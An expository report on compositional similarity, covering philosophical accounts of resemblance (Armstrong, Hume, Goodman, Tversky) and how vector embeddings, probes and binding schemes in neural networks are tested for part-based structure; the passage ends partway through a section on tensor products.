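# Compositional similarity: when representations built from parts count as alike, and how neural networks are tested for such structure

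## What does it mean for two composed representations to be similar?

Compositional similarity is the likeness that two complex things have because of their parts. A red square and a red circle share a colour but differ in shape, a red square and a blue square share a shape but differ in colour, and a red square and a blue circle share neither. A natural rule, the shared-part criterion, counts two such items as similar when they share one part and differ in the other. If f(a, b) is the result of combining part a with part b, then f(a, b) and f(a, c) are similar by this rule because a occurs in both, while b differs from c.

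The criterion appears in several fields, usually in passing. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025), an encyclopedia entry on the view that thinking has a language-like format, says that the thought that the wave crashed on the beach is similar to the thought that the wave receded on the beach. It attributes this to their common syntactic structure rather than their common words, so the pattern of combination has to count among the things two thoughts can share. In machine learning, *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) observes that in a compositionally structured code, a red circle is more similar to a blue circle than to a blue square. This comparative claim, that a pair with a part in common is more alike than a pair without one, is easier to test than the claim that two representations are similar,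 which requires a threshold.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Consumer Automation* (2024) uses "compositional similarity" in a different sense, for the idea that a similarity score itself breaks down into components, and traces this idea to the psychologist Amos Tversky's feature-based model of 1977. In this report, the term refers to similarity between representations that are built from parts.

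### Parts, roles and vectors

Compositionality is a property of a whole system of expressions. In the usual formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) uses as its reference point, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, give the example "the kitten sleeps quietly", whose meaning is a function of the meanings of "the kitten" and "sleeps quietly". The idiom "pull strings" doesn't fit this pattern, since nobody could work out that it means using one's influence from the meanings of "pull" and "strings". The definition relates an expression to its own parts, so it takes a further step to reach a claim about how similar two expressions are.

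A constituent is a part from which a complex expression is built. In Porot and Mandelbaum's example, "the candidate from Trenton has a toupee", the phrase "the candidate from Trenton" is a constituent, but "Trenton has" is not. Some representations have no such parts. One can remove the word "red" from the phrase "a red dog", but the patch of a picture that shows the dog's redness also shows its shape. Other non-linguistic representations look more like language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of road signs, where a red ring with a diagonal bar appears over a left-turning arrow on one sign and over a truck on another, and contributes much the same meaning to both.

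In "Spot bit Jane", an example from Plate's *Estimating analogical similarity by dot-products of Holographic Reduced Representations*, the biter and the bitten are roles, and Spot and Jane are their fillers. Binding means recording which filler goes with which role. Properties also need to be bound to objects. A scene with a green square and a blue triangle contains the same colours and shapes as one with a green triangle and a blue square, so a representation can distinguish them only if it records which colour goes with which shape.

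All this is easy to apply to English, where the words are visible on the page. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) raises the question of where the complex expression and its constituents come from in brains and artificial neural networks, if the "meanings" are long lists of activation values. A network's list of numbers for a word, sentence or image is called an embedding, and nothing in it marks where one part ends and another begins.

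McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a toy example with two numbers per embedding. Let "dogs" be [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" be [0.6, 1.8]. If the network combines words by adding, "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. The usual way to compare such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

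Here u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For these numbers, the cosine is about 0.78 between "dogs jump" and "dogs", and about 0.17 between "dogs" and "jump".

Another way to examine embeddings is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from an embedding. For example, a researcher can train a probe on the embeddings of many coloured shapes, each labelled with its colour, and then test whether it correctly predicts the colour of shapes outside the training data.

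### Three claims that come apart

Someone who calls the red square and the red circle similar may mean that the two shapes share a part, that their representations share a part, or that their representations lie close together in a vector space. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true when either of the others is false.

Two things can share a part even when their representations do not. If a catalogue numbered the four coloured shapes from 1 to 4, the numerals 1 and 2 would have no common part that stands for red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives a linguistic example, pairing "book thieves" with "biblioklepts", which have the same meaning although only the phrase has "book" as a constituent. "Book thieves" shares a word with "book lovers", and replacing it with "biblioklepts" removes that shared word without changing the meaning.

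Words can also share a part without having similar meanings. "Trenchcoat" and "turncoat" both contain "coat", but a trenchcoat is a coat and a turncoat is a person who changes sides. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) built a test set of such cases in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* to see whether language models infer that things are related because their names overlap.

Two representations can be close even when the inputs they represent have no parts in common. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, mentions a system that represents arithmetic expressions by their results. The expressions 7 + 1 and 2 × 4 share no numeral or operation, but such a system gives both of them the vector for 8.

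Two representations can share parts without being close, although closeness is what people are most tempted to infer from shared parts. A simple code for the four items, of a kind that Lippl and Stachenfeld use, has two numbers for colour ([1, 0] for red, [0, 1] for blue) and two for shape ([1, 0] for square, [0, 1] for circle), so the red square is [1, 0, 1, 0]. Multiplying the two shape numbers by three changes the red square to [1, 0, 3, 0], but every part is still there and just as easy to read.

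| Pair | Part in common | Cosine, plain code | Cosine, shape numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square, red circle | red | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| red square, blue square | square | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| red square, blue circle | none | 0 | 0 |

In the plain code, the criterion and the cosines agree perfectly. In the stretched code, two pairs that each have exactly one part in common have cosines of 0.1 and 0.9. McCoy and colleagues point out that stretching, rotating or shifting a vector space need not destroy its compositional structure, since a network can undo the change. But stretching and shifting change cosines, so a low cosine is weak evidence that two representations have no part in common.

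Some ways of combining vectors can produce a composite that is similar neither to its parts nor to other composites that share one of those parts. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) describes binding operations that resemble multiplication, where the vector for "redcircle" is at right angles to both "red" and "circle", yet anyone who has the composite and one element can recover the other. For the tensor product, from which these operations derive, the dot product of a⊗b with a⊗c equals (a · a)(b · c). If the vectors for circle and square are at right angles, b · c is zero, so the vectors for red circle and red square are also at right angles, despite having red in common.

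So the three claims need assumptions to connect them. Andreas links parts in the world to parts in the representation by requiring that the representation of a whole equal some fixed combination of the representations of its parts. Lippl and Stachenfeld link parts in the representation to closeness by defining a code as "compositionally structured" if the dot product of the vectors for two inputs depends only on how many components the inputs share. The plain code above meets this definition, but the stretched one does not.

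Andreas proves something weaker from less. Suppose that explicit composition reproduces each representation to within an error ε, that the vectors for any two basic parts lie at most one unit apart and at most one unit from zero, and that combining parts never produces a gap larger than the gaps between the parts added together. Then

distance between two representations ≤ number of edits between their structures + 2ε

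where an edit is a step such as swapping one part for another. The red square and the red circle are one edit apart, so their vectors can be at most 1 + 2ε apart; for the red square and the blue circle the limit is 2 + 2ε. But this is only a ceiling. The blue circle could lie right next to the red square without breaking it, and so the comparative form of the criterion does not follow. Nor does the result cover cosine similarity, because a vector has no angle with zero.

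### Rearranged parts and near neighbours

"Spot bit Jane" and "Jane bit Spot" contain the same three words. If the parts are words, the criterion does not apply, because it requires one part to change. If the parts are fillers bound to roles, such as Spot-as-biter, the sentences share only the biting. The choice of parts therefore determines whether the sentences count as similar. Intuition does not help much either. Porot and Mandelbaum describe "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" as having almost the same meaning, whereas McCoy and colleagues use "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" to stress that the meanings differ.

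Adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same sum in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same embedding and a cosine of exactly 1. Encodings with binding can distinguish such cases. Plate encoded the episode "Spot bit Jane, causing Jane to flee from Spot" and compared it with others by dot product. An episode in which another dog bit another person scored 0.70 on average, while one in which a person bit a dog and the dog fled scored 0.47. Hahn et al. (2003) argue that specifying a complex object, whether a face, a sound or a sentence, requires giving the relations among its features as well as the features.

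A red square and an orange square raise a different problem. They meet the criterion, because "square" recurs and only the colour changes, but red and orange are themselves alike. A rule that only counts common parts makes the orange and blue squares equally similar to the red one, which seems wrong. *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (2022) gives a formal measure that avoids this. Two small structures get a similarity of zero unless they have the same layout and differ in at most one symbol. If they differ in one, their similarity is that of the two differing symbols, estimated from the contexts in which each symbol occurs. Applied to the coloured squares, which differ only in colour, the measure would rate the orange square as more similar to the red one than the blue square is.

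This confounds measurements of a network. Its vectors for the red square and the orange square may be close together because both contain square, because red is close to orange, or both. Adding an orange circle to the comparison would help separate these explanations. If the shared shape matters, the red square should be closer to the orange square than to the orange circle.

### Behaviour and internal vectors

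Researchers look for compositional structure in a network in two broad ways. They can test its behaviour on new combinations, for example by training it on a red square, a red circle and a blue square, then checking whether it responds correctly to a blue circle. They can also measure its internal vectors by comparing distances, checking whether sums of part-vectors reproduce the vector for the whole, or training probes.

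Compositional structure in a model's representations does not guarantee correct behaviour. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied kernel models, which learn by comparing each new input with their training examples, and gave them representations that satisfy the definition above exactly. On a new pair of familiar components, such a model can only add a value for one component to a value for the other. This is enough for additive tasks, but it fails on equivalence, where a learner who knows that A goes with B and B with C should conclude that A goes with C.

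Correct behaviour does not show how a system produced it. Nefdt and Potts distinguish outcome compositionality, where inputs and outputs merely look compositional, from process compositionality, where the system actually combines the parts. For example, a speaker who uses "better late than never" correctly may have memorised the whole phrase. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested language models on tasks of the form g(f(x)), where the output of f is the input to g, and found both compositional processing and direct processing that skips the composition.

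Dhar and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same language models, from four families released in 2023 and 2024. One task was to judge whether a sentence with an added adjective still implies the sentence without it, as "the runner set a new record" implies "the runner set a record". The smallest LLaMA-2 model scored 78 out of 100, and the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. Probes of the models' internal states performed above chance throughout, and their results changed little between versions. Dhar and colleagues caution that a probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) argues that linear probes, the simplest kind, are also not enough to test for binding, because separating all the possible pairings of features linearly may take exponentially many dimensions.

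## Is sharing a part enough to make two complex things similar?

Some philosophers have gone further than the shared-part criterion and held that all similarity consists in having something in common. The best-known modern version comes from David Armstrong, who believed in universals, properties that many things can literally share. On this view, a red square and a red circle resemble each other because one universal, redness, is present in both. As Eddon (2007) explains in *Armstrong on Quantities and Resemblance*, Armstrong also had to account for resemblance between properties. Red is more like orange than like blue, and a mass of five grams is more like a mass of four grams than like a mass of a tonne. If sharing explains all similarity, properties must also have parts to share.

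Armstrong held that two properties are similar to the extent that they share constituents, and not similar at all if they share none. Philosophers call this the partial identity account, because it treats similar properties as partly identical. For example, any extended object with a mass of five grams has a part with a mass of four grams, so Armstrong counted the four-gram property as a constituent of the five-gram property. Eddon compares quantities on this account to Russian dolls, where the largest doll has more dolls in common with the second largest than with the third.

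### Likeness without a common part

David Hume had given a counterexample two centuries earlier, in a note to *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume took blue, green and scarlet to be simple ideas, which have no parts, but blue and green are more alike than blue and scarlet. He added that all simple ideas resemble one another in being simple. That likeness can't come from a shared part, because an idea with one part for its simplicity and another for its colour would not be simple.

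Hume also discussed a case very close to the four coloured shapes. Someone who looks at a globe of white marble cannot separate its colour from its form. After seeing a black marble globe and a white cube, they notice that the white globe resembles each in a different way. Thinking about the white globe's shape alone then means thinking of the whole globe while attending to its resemblance to the black one. Armstrong would explain the likeness of the white globe and the white cube by the whiteness they share. Hume held that people notice the likeness first, and that this leads them to talk about the globe's colour as if it were a separate ingredient.

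Baxter (2011), in *Hume, Distinctions of Reason, and Differential Resemblance*, argues that this explanation leads to a contradiction. The white globe is like the white cube in colour and unlike it in shape. But Hume held that the globe's colour and shape are both identical to the globe, so the globe is like the cube in the same respect in which it is unlike it. Baxter thinks the natural ways to avoid this contradiction fail, but that Hume was right that something without parts can be like another thing in one respect and unlike it in another. The counterexample may therefore hold even if Hume's explanation of it fails.

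Massin, in *Determinables and Brute Similarities*, supports the counterexample with a different argument. Suppose that what makes red and yellow alike is distinct from what makes them differ. A shade of red and a shade of yellow must resemble each other as colours; nobody can conceive of them not doing so. What makes them alike must therefore belong to the shades themselves, and each shade must consist of one ingredient that accounts for the likeness and another that accounts for the difference. Massin doubts that anyone has ever perceived either ingredient. The alternative is "brute" similarity, where the two shades, each taken as a whole, account for both their likeness and their difference. Massin also applies the argument to Armstrong's masses.

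Eddon attacks the partial identity account on quantities, where Armstrong thought it did best. Nested constituents put masses in order, but an order does not determine how similar they are. Suppose there were only three masses, of 1, 10 and 11 grams, each containing the ones below it. The 10-gram property would then differ from each of its neighbours by a single constituent, so the account would make it as similar to 1 gram as to 11 grams. If masses form a continuum, any two of them share infinitely many constituents, and counting these cannot determine how similar the two are. The account therefore needs a distance between masses, but a distance is enough to compare masses without constituents.

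Similarity between directions is even harder to explain by shared parts. Take three electric field vectors of equal strength, one pointing north, one 10 degrees clockwise from north and one 20 degrees clockwise. The first is more like the second than the third, but Eddon finds no constituents that the directions could share to explain this. The cosines of the two angles from north, 0.98 and 0.94, give the correct order of similarity without reference to parts.

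Morganti (2010), in *The Partial Identity Account of Partial Similarity Revisited*, replies to each of these objections. On his account, masses of 46, 47 and 1,235 grams share a part of 46 units, with leftovers of 1 and 1,189 units, and the 46-gram mass is more like the one with the smaller leftover. This gives the right answer, but only by comparing the sizes of the leftovers, so the account still relies on the measure of mass, much as Eddon said. For directions, Morganti analyses a vector into a length and two angles, each an ordinary quantity. Angles are awkward as nested quantities, though, because 1 degree and 359 degrees are almost the same direction. Eddon also objects that positive and negative charges have no constituents in common, and Morganti explains their likeness by their causal roles. That limits the theory considerably, since some likeness then depends on something other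 than common parts.

Another of Morganti's replies matters more for composed representations. Butane and isobutane each consist of four carbon atoms and ten hydrogen atoms, joined by thirteen bonds. The philosopher Adam Pautz had used such cases to argue that two things can have all their constituents in common without being exactly alike. Morganti replies that the list of constituents should include properties that describe an atom's place in the molecule, such as being bonded to one carbon and three hydrogens. Butane has two carbon atoms with that property and isobutane has three. Butane's other two carbons are each bonded to two carbons and two hydrogens, while isobutane's remaining carbon is bonded to three carbons and one hydrogen. The two molecules therefore share some constituents but not all. Including each word's place in the sentence distinguishes "Spot bit Jane" from "Jane bit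 Spot" in the same way.

On balance, Hume's objection succeeds against the claim that things are alike *only if* they share a part. It does little to undermine the shared-part criterion, because that criterion is about complex things and says that sharing a part is *enough* to make them alike.

### When every pair shares equally many properties

Nelson Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) argues against the claim that sharing one property makes two things similar. Any two things have some property in common, so everything would be similar to everything. If similarity required sharing every property, no two things would be similar. Nor does it help to say that a and b are more alike than c and d if they have more properties in common. Goodman shows that, on a generous view of what counts as a property, any two things have exactly as many in common as any other two.

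The count is easy to check on the four coloured shapes. Let every class of things correspond to a property, the property of belonging to that class. Four items form 15 classes, leaving out the empty one. The red square and the red circle belong together to four of them: the class containing just those two, the same class with the blue square added, the same class with the blue circle added, and the class of all four. The red square and the blue circle also belong together to four. In a world of n things, any two share

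2^(n−2) properties out of 2^n − 1

whatever they look like.

Blumson shows in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that the problem arises even without Goodman's use of classes, which invites the natural objection that "being either the red square or the blue circle" isn't a real property. A theorem of Satosi Watanabe's gives the same result for predicates, if they can be combined freely with "and", "or" and "not". For any two distinguishable things, the number of predicates that both satisfy then equals the number that only the first satisfies and the number that only the second satisfies. If similarity is the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one of the two has, it is one third for every such pair, or 4 / (4 + 4 + 4) for the coloured shapes. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it would make an ugly duckling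 and a swan as similar as two swans.

Blumson examines whether the artificial properties could be banned using Armstrong's rules, which allow "red and square" as a property if some object is both, but allow no properties of the form "a or b". The word "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and square", so redness breaks the rule against "or" unless being red and being both red and square are the same property. The same reasoning applies to "square", so being red and being square would have to be a single property, and no object could have more than one property. Two different objects would then have no properties in common, and every pair would have a similarity of zero instead of a third.

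Blumson's own solution is to count all properties but weight them differently. A property made with "and" should weigh at least as much as its components, and one made with "or" at most as much. The weights must also allow "red or orange" to count for more than "yellow or purple", since red and orange things are alike in colour. This preserves the idea that common properties make things similar, but the weights already contain the information that red is like orange. Blumson also concedes that a problem remains for quantities, since a two-kilogram object and a three-kilogram object share infinitely many properties of the form "weighing between one and r kilograms".

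Goodman considered weighting shared properties by importance but distrusted the idea, because importance changes with the context and the observer. At an airport check-in, a spectator may group the luggage by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Goodman also describes three glasses, two holding colourless liquid and one holding red. The colourless pair looks more alike, but if one of that pair is water, the other is hydrochloric acid, and the red liquid is dyed water, the two glasses of water will seem more alike to a thirsty person who knows this.

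He also raised the opposite worry. Once someone specifies the property that matters, the word "similar" adds nothing. To say that the red square and the red circle are similar in being red is just to say that both are red. The shared-part criterion would then be trivially true. To avoid this, it has to yield comparisons that could turn out wrong, such as predictions about which pairs people will judge to be more alike.

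Goodman's essay also gives a reason to be careful about using similarity measurements to discover parts. If one disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red, each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, a group of embeddings could all lie close to one another even if no constituent is common to all of them.

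### Weighing common parts against differences

Amos Tversky turned the idea of weighted properties into a testable theory. In the contrast model, which Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, derived from a set of assumptions about how people order pairs by similarity, each object is a set of features. If A is the set for object a and B the set for object b, then

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

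Here A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and the nonnegative weights θ, α and β set how much each of the three terms counts. In Tversky's account, people faced with a task extract a short list of relevant features. The theory avoids Goodman's count because the model applies to this list rather than to a full inventory of an object's properties.

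For the coloured shapes, let the features be colour and shape, with θ = 1 and α = β = ½. Suppose f adds up the weights of the features in a set, with weight c for either colour and s for either shape. The red square and the red circle share the colour red but differ in shape, so their score is c − ½s − ½s, or c − s.

| Pair | Score | Colour and shape equal (c = 1, s = 1) | Shape more prominent (c = 1, s = 3) |
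|---|---|---|---|
| red square, red circle | c − s | 0 | −2 |
| red square, blue square | s − c | 0 | 2 |
| red square, blue circle | −(c + s) | −2 | −4 |

The scores have no natural zero, so a score of −2 does not mean that a pair is dissimilar. Scores can be compared only within one setting of the weights. The pair that shares only red gets −2 in the last column, and the pair that shares nothing gets the same score in the column before. The scores come with no threshold that would make "a red square and a red circle are similar" simply true or false.

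Within a column, the red square is more similar to the red circle than to the blue circle by 2c, which is positive whatever the weights, as long as colour has some weight. This is an example of what Tversky called monotonicity, the principle that similarity increases when common features are added or distinctive features are removed. For example, if the features are the straight lines that make up letters, E should be more similar to F than to I. Monotonicity doesn't determine whether the red square is more similar to the red circle or to the blue square, because the two pairs share different features. That comparison depends on the weights.

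Tversky mainly objected to treating similarity as closeness in a space. Distances are symmetric, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. The contrast model allows this if α is larger than β, because the distinctive features of the first country mentioned then count more against similarity, and the less prominent country has less that sets it apart. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it could not reproduce such judgments without some adjustment.

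Distances also limit how far apart two things can be when both are near a third. In a counterexample Tversky borrowed from William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of its location, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The same happens with the coloured shapes. The blue square shares its shape with the red square, and the red square shares its colour with the red circle, but the blue square and the red circle share neither colour nor shape.

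If its features are plain labels, the contrast model misses the likeness of red and orange. For ordered qualities, such as musical pitch, Tversky suggested representing each value by a set that overlaps with its neighbours' sets. Red and orange could then share most of their elements. This works formally, but it gives parts to a colour that looks simple in order to match the similarities people report. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky's model, argues more generally that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define them in advance and independently of context. This is a minor problem for the coloured shapes, because the experimenter chooses the colours and shapes, but a serious one for natural images and sentences, where the list of features is itself a guess.

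Ritov, Gati and Tversky (1990), in *Differential Weighting of Common and Distinctive Components*, measured how much a shared part contributes to similarity. They added a component to both members of a pair and recorded the rise in rated similarity, then added it to only one member and recorded the fall. Dividing the rise by the sum of the rise and the fall gives W, the relative weight of a common part. A value above 0.5 means that adding the part to both members raises similarity more than adding it to only one lowers it.

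In their first experiment, 88 students rated the similarity of pairs on a scale from 1 to 20. Some pairs were descriptions of people, such as a high school teacher and a tax consultant, and others were drawings of landscapes. The experimenters could add a component, such as "naturalist" to a description or a cloud to a drawing. Among the half of the students who saw all the components of a pair at once, a common component raised the similarity of descriptions by 6.50 points on average, while a distinctive one lowered it by 0.27. For drawings, a common component raised similarity by 1.06 points and a distinctive one lowered it by 2.72. The median W was 0.94 for descriptions and 0.26 for drawings.

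A shared part can count for almost everything in a similarity judgment or for rather little. Ritov and colleagues traced the difference to how strongly the parts form a coherent whole, rather than to whether people see words or pictures. Breaking up a picture tended to raise W, the weight of common parts, although the effect was sometimes small. Scrambling the objects in natural scenes raised it from 0.51 to 0.58. Imposing structure on verbal descriptions lowered it. When they presented the same items once in words and once in pictures, they found no systematic difference. People tend to count matches when they compare lists of traits, but not when they compare coherent scenes. Similarity judgments about the phrase "red circle" therefore may not predict judgments about a drawing of a red circle, or the reverse.

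### Parts in the same role

Tversky's sets have no internal order. For example, we might compare a picture of a red square above a blue circle with two others, one of a red triangle above a green star and one of a green star above a red triangle. A plain list of colours and shapes makes both equally similar to the original, because each shares only the colour red with it, even though the red shape is on top in only the first.

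Dedre Gentner, Arthur Markman, Robert Goldstone and other psychologists developed an alternative called structural alignment. According to this theory, people compare two scenes by first working out which elements correspond, taking into account the relations among them. For example, the top object in one picture would normally correspond to the top object in the other. A shared feature, such as colour, then adds more to the similarity of the scenes when it belongs to corresponding objects than when it belongs to objects that do not correspond.

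One could imitate this in the contrast model by adding features such as "red on top", much as Morganti added the atom's place in the molecule. But such features fix each object's role before the comparison starts, whereas in alignment the role depends partly on what the object is being compared with. For example, if one picture is an upside-down copy of the other, a viewer may well match the two red squares, although one is at the top and the other at the bottom.

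### Ranking changes to a phrase

An experiment with phrases shows how much roles matter when the words stay the same. In *Phrase similarity in humans and machines*, Gershman and Tenenbaum (2015) gave 25 people 30 short phrases, such as "A young woman in front of an old man", and asked them to rank four altered versions of each by how similar they were in meaning to the original. The table lists the versions by average rank, from most to least similar.

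| Change | Example | Constituents changed |
|---|---|---|
| rewording with the same meaning | An old man behind a young woman | 0 |
| preposition | A young woman behind an old man | 1 |
| adjectives | An old woman in front of a young man | 2 |
| nouns | A young man in front of an old woman | 3 |

All the differences between average ranks were statistically significant except the one between the rewording and the changed preposition. The last column explains the order as Gershman and Tenenbaum do, by supposing that a reader builds a mental model of the scene from three constituents: a woman in front of a man, a young woman, and an old man. Changing the preposition alters only the spatial relation. Swapping the adjectives leaves a woman in front of a man but changes both people's ages, and swapping the nouns alters all three constituents.

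If the parts are words, these results contradict the shared-part criterion. The versions with exchanged adjectives and exchanged nouns contain exactly the same words as the original, but people ranked them last. They ranked the rewording first, although it replaces "in front of" with "behind".

Gershman and Tenenbaum then tested six computational models that build a vector for the phrase from the vectors of its words, each 100 numbers long. The simplest two added the word vectors or multiplied them entry by entry. Another two also added or multiplied, but step by step, following the phrase's grammatical structure. The last two were neural networks from 2011 and 2012, a recursive autoencoder and a matrix-vector recursive network, which had learned from text how to combine the vectors of neighbouring constituents. Gershman and Tenenbaum ranked the versions by their distance from the original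 phrase, and none of the six models reproduced the human order. Using cosine similarity gave essentially the same results.

The model that adds word vectors was certain to fail because a sum ignores word order. Swapping the adjectives or nouns leaves the sum unchanged, so the swapped versions are at zero distance from the original, closer than the rewording that preserves its meaning.

To give the models a better chance, Gershman and Tenenbaum also fitted a regression that predicted the human ranks from pairs of phrase vectors, and tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. Most of the correlations with human judgments were still indistinguishable from zero. The sum and product models did better because they ranked the rewording and the changed preposition above the other two versions. But they got the order wrong within each group of two, which is unsurprising because both versions in a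 group consist of the same words.

Gershman and Tenenbaum take the regression's failure as a sign that the problem goes deeper than a lack of training on the task. The failure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a regression of this form on vectors of 100 numbers has 10,000 coefficients and was fitted to only 119 phrase pairs, so it could easily have missed information in the vectors. Gershman and Tenenbaum suggest constraining the regression in future work. The results also come from older models that built phrases from fixed word vectors, so they don't show how current language models, which take account of each word's position and context, would rank the same phrases.

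In a second experiment, 20 people imagined each of the same phrases as a scene and ranked the four altered scenes by how likely each was to follow the original. For example, a young woman can easily step behind an old man, but the two can't exchange ages. These ranks correlated with the similarity ranks from the first experiment at r = 0.87.

Gershman and Tenenbaum see this as support for the transformational account of similarity, which Hahn, Chater and Richardson proposed in 2003. On this account, two things are more similar when a simpler series of operations turns one into the other. Turning the red square into the red circle takes one operation, a change of shape, and turning it into the blue circle takes two. Common parts matter because they don't need to change. The account can also explain why blue is more similar to green than to scarlet without giving blue and green a common part,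 if changing blue to green is a smaller operation than changing blue to scarlet. It can allow similarity to be asymmetric too, since changing one thing into another may be easier than changing it back.

The correlation of 0.87 is less decisive than it seems because it includes the large differences between the four kinds of change. It could be high even if the two groups of people agreed little about, for example, which preposition changes were the mildest. The correlation also doesn't show whether likelihood explains similarity or the reverse. *Using Tversky's contrast model to investigate how features of similarity affect judgments* (Galesic, Goode and colleagues, 2018) discusses the representativeness heuristic, the idea that people use similarity to judge likelihood. If Gershman and Tenenbaum's participants did that, they may have ranked a scene as likely to come next because it resembled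 the one before, and the rankings in the second experiment would be another measure of similarity.

The rankings also do not distinguish the transformational account from the contrast model. If the three constituents of the scene are treated as Tversky's features, the rewording shares three features with the original, the version with a changed preposition shares two, the version with changed adjectives shares one, and the version with changed nouns shares none. Monotonicity determines the order in five of the six comparisons between these versions, whatever the weights. People's average ranks agree with all five, though the advantage of the rewording over the changed preposition was not significant. The contrast model also matches the ranks in the sixth comparison, between changing the preposition and changing the adjectives, if the ages of the two people in the scene together have more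 weight than their positions. The transformational account gives the same order by counting operations, because each changed constituent is one that the phrases no longer share.

The transformational account also has its own version of Goodman's problem. If "replace the red square with the blue circle" counts as a single operation, the blue circle is as close to the red square as the red circle is. Someone has to decide which operations are basic, as someone had to decide which properties count. The account is better suited than a list of features to describing scenes and events, where people have some idea of what can easily change into what, but it has no clear advantage for coloured shapes.

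### A version of the criterion that survives

A narrower criterion still holds. For a fixed set of relevant roles and possible fillers, two composed items that differ in some roles are more similar if another role has the same filler in both than if it has different fillers, provided that the role matters in the context and everything else stays the same. So the red square is more similar to the red circle than to the blue circle. By this criterion, sharing the word "Spot" does not make "Jane bit Spot" more similar to "Spot bit Jane", because Spot is bitten in the first and is the biter in the second.

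This version only compares pairs, so it does not imply that any pair is similar outright. It allows blue and green to be alike without a common part. It also does not settle whether the red square is more like the red circle or the blue square, or whether it is more like a red circle or an orange square, because those answers depend on the weights and on how alike the fillers are. If someone tests a network's embeddings against human similarity, failing to place the red square closer to the red circle than to the blue circle counts against the network, but a preference for shape over colour may only mean that the network weights the parts differently from people.

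## How can a vector have parts, and when does closeness reflect them?

The phrase "red square" contains the word "red", but a list of activation values need not contain anything that looks like "red". Van Gelder (1989) argues in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* that such a list can still have constituents, because there are two ways to build a whole from parts. A concatenative scheme puts the parts themselves into the whole, as "P & Q" contains "P". A functional scheme requires only reliable, general procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. Van Gelder's slogan "representations of structure need not be structured representations" summed up his reply to critics who thought that networks lacked compositional structure.

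Van Gelder's example of a functional scheme is Gödel numbering, which turns each formula of logic into a single number. Each symbol has a code, and the formula's number is the product of successive primes raised to those codes. If "~" (not) has code 3 and "P" has code 5, the number for "~P" is 2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1,944. Factorising 1,944 recovers the codes 3 and 5, although neither digit appears in the numeral.

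Gödel numbers also show that similar expressions can be far apart even when their parts are recoverable. Suppose "Q" has code 7. Then "~Q" is 2³ × 3⁷ = 17,496, more than 15,000 away from "~P", even though both contain "~". A pair of symbols with codes 8 and 2 is 2⁸ × 3² = 2,304, only 360 away from "~P", despite having no symbols in common with it. Van Gelder thought neural networks did better, because researchers who analysed their internal vectors were finding that expressions with similar grammatical structure had nearby vectors. But the definition of a functional scheme doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on how the scheme combines the parts.

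### Adding vectors

The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them. The sum has the same number of dimensions as its parts and is similar to each of them, but less so as more parts are added. If the parts are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, the cosine between a sum of k parts and any one of them is 1/√k, which is 0.58 for three parts and 0.1 for a hundred.

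Adding vectors discards how they were grouped, because (a + b) + (c + d) equals (a + c) + (b + d). Researchers call this problem the "superposition catastrophe" (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*). Averaging has the same defect.

*Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2010) discusses a less obvious drawback of averaging. The average of the vectors for "brown" and "cow" lies between them, but a brown cow is not something halfway between brown and a cow. Combining the two words should give a more specific idea, but averaging them gives a vaguer one.

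### Tensor products

A network can represent roles by reserving a separate group of units for each. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Its input had seven groups of units, one for each letter in a seven-letter window. This form of concatenation has two drawbacks. The input cannot hold an eighth letter, and a letter in the third position activates none of the units that the same letter activates in the fourth.

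Smolensky's alternative represents roles by vectors too, and binds a filler to a role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The result is the tensor product, written f ⊗ r. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives an example with the vectors (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.6). Concatenating them gives a list of six numbers in which both are plain to see. Their tensor product has nine numbers, arranged here as a grid:

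| | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| **0.3** | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| **0.2** | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

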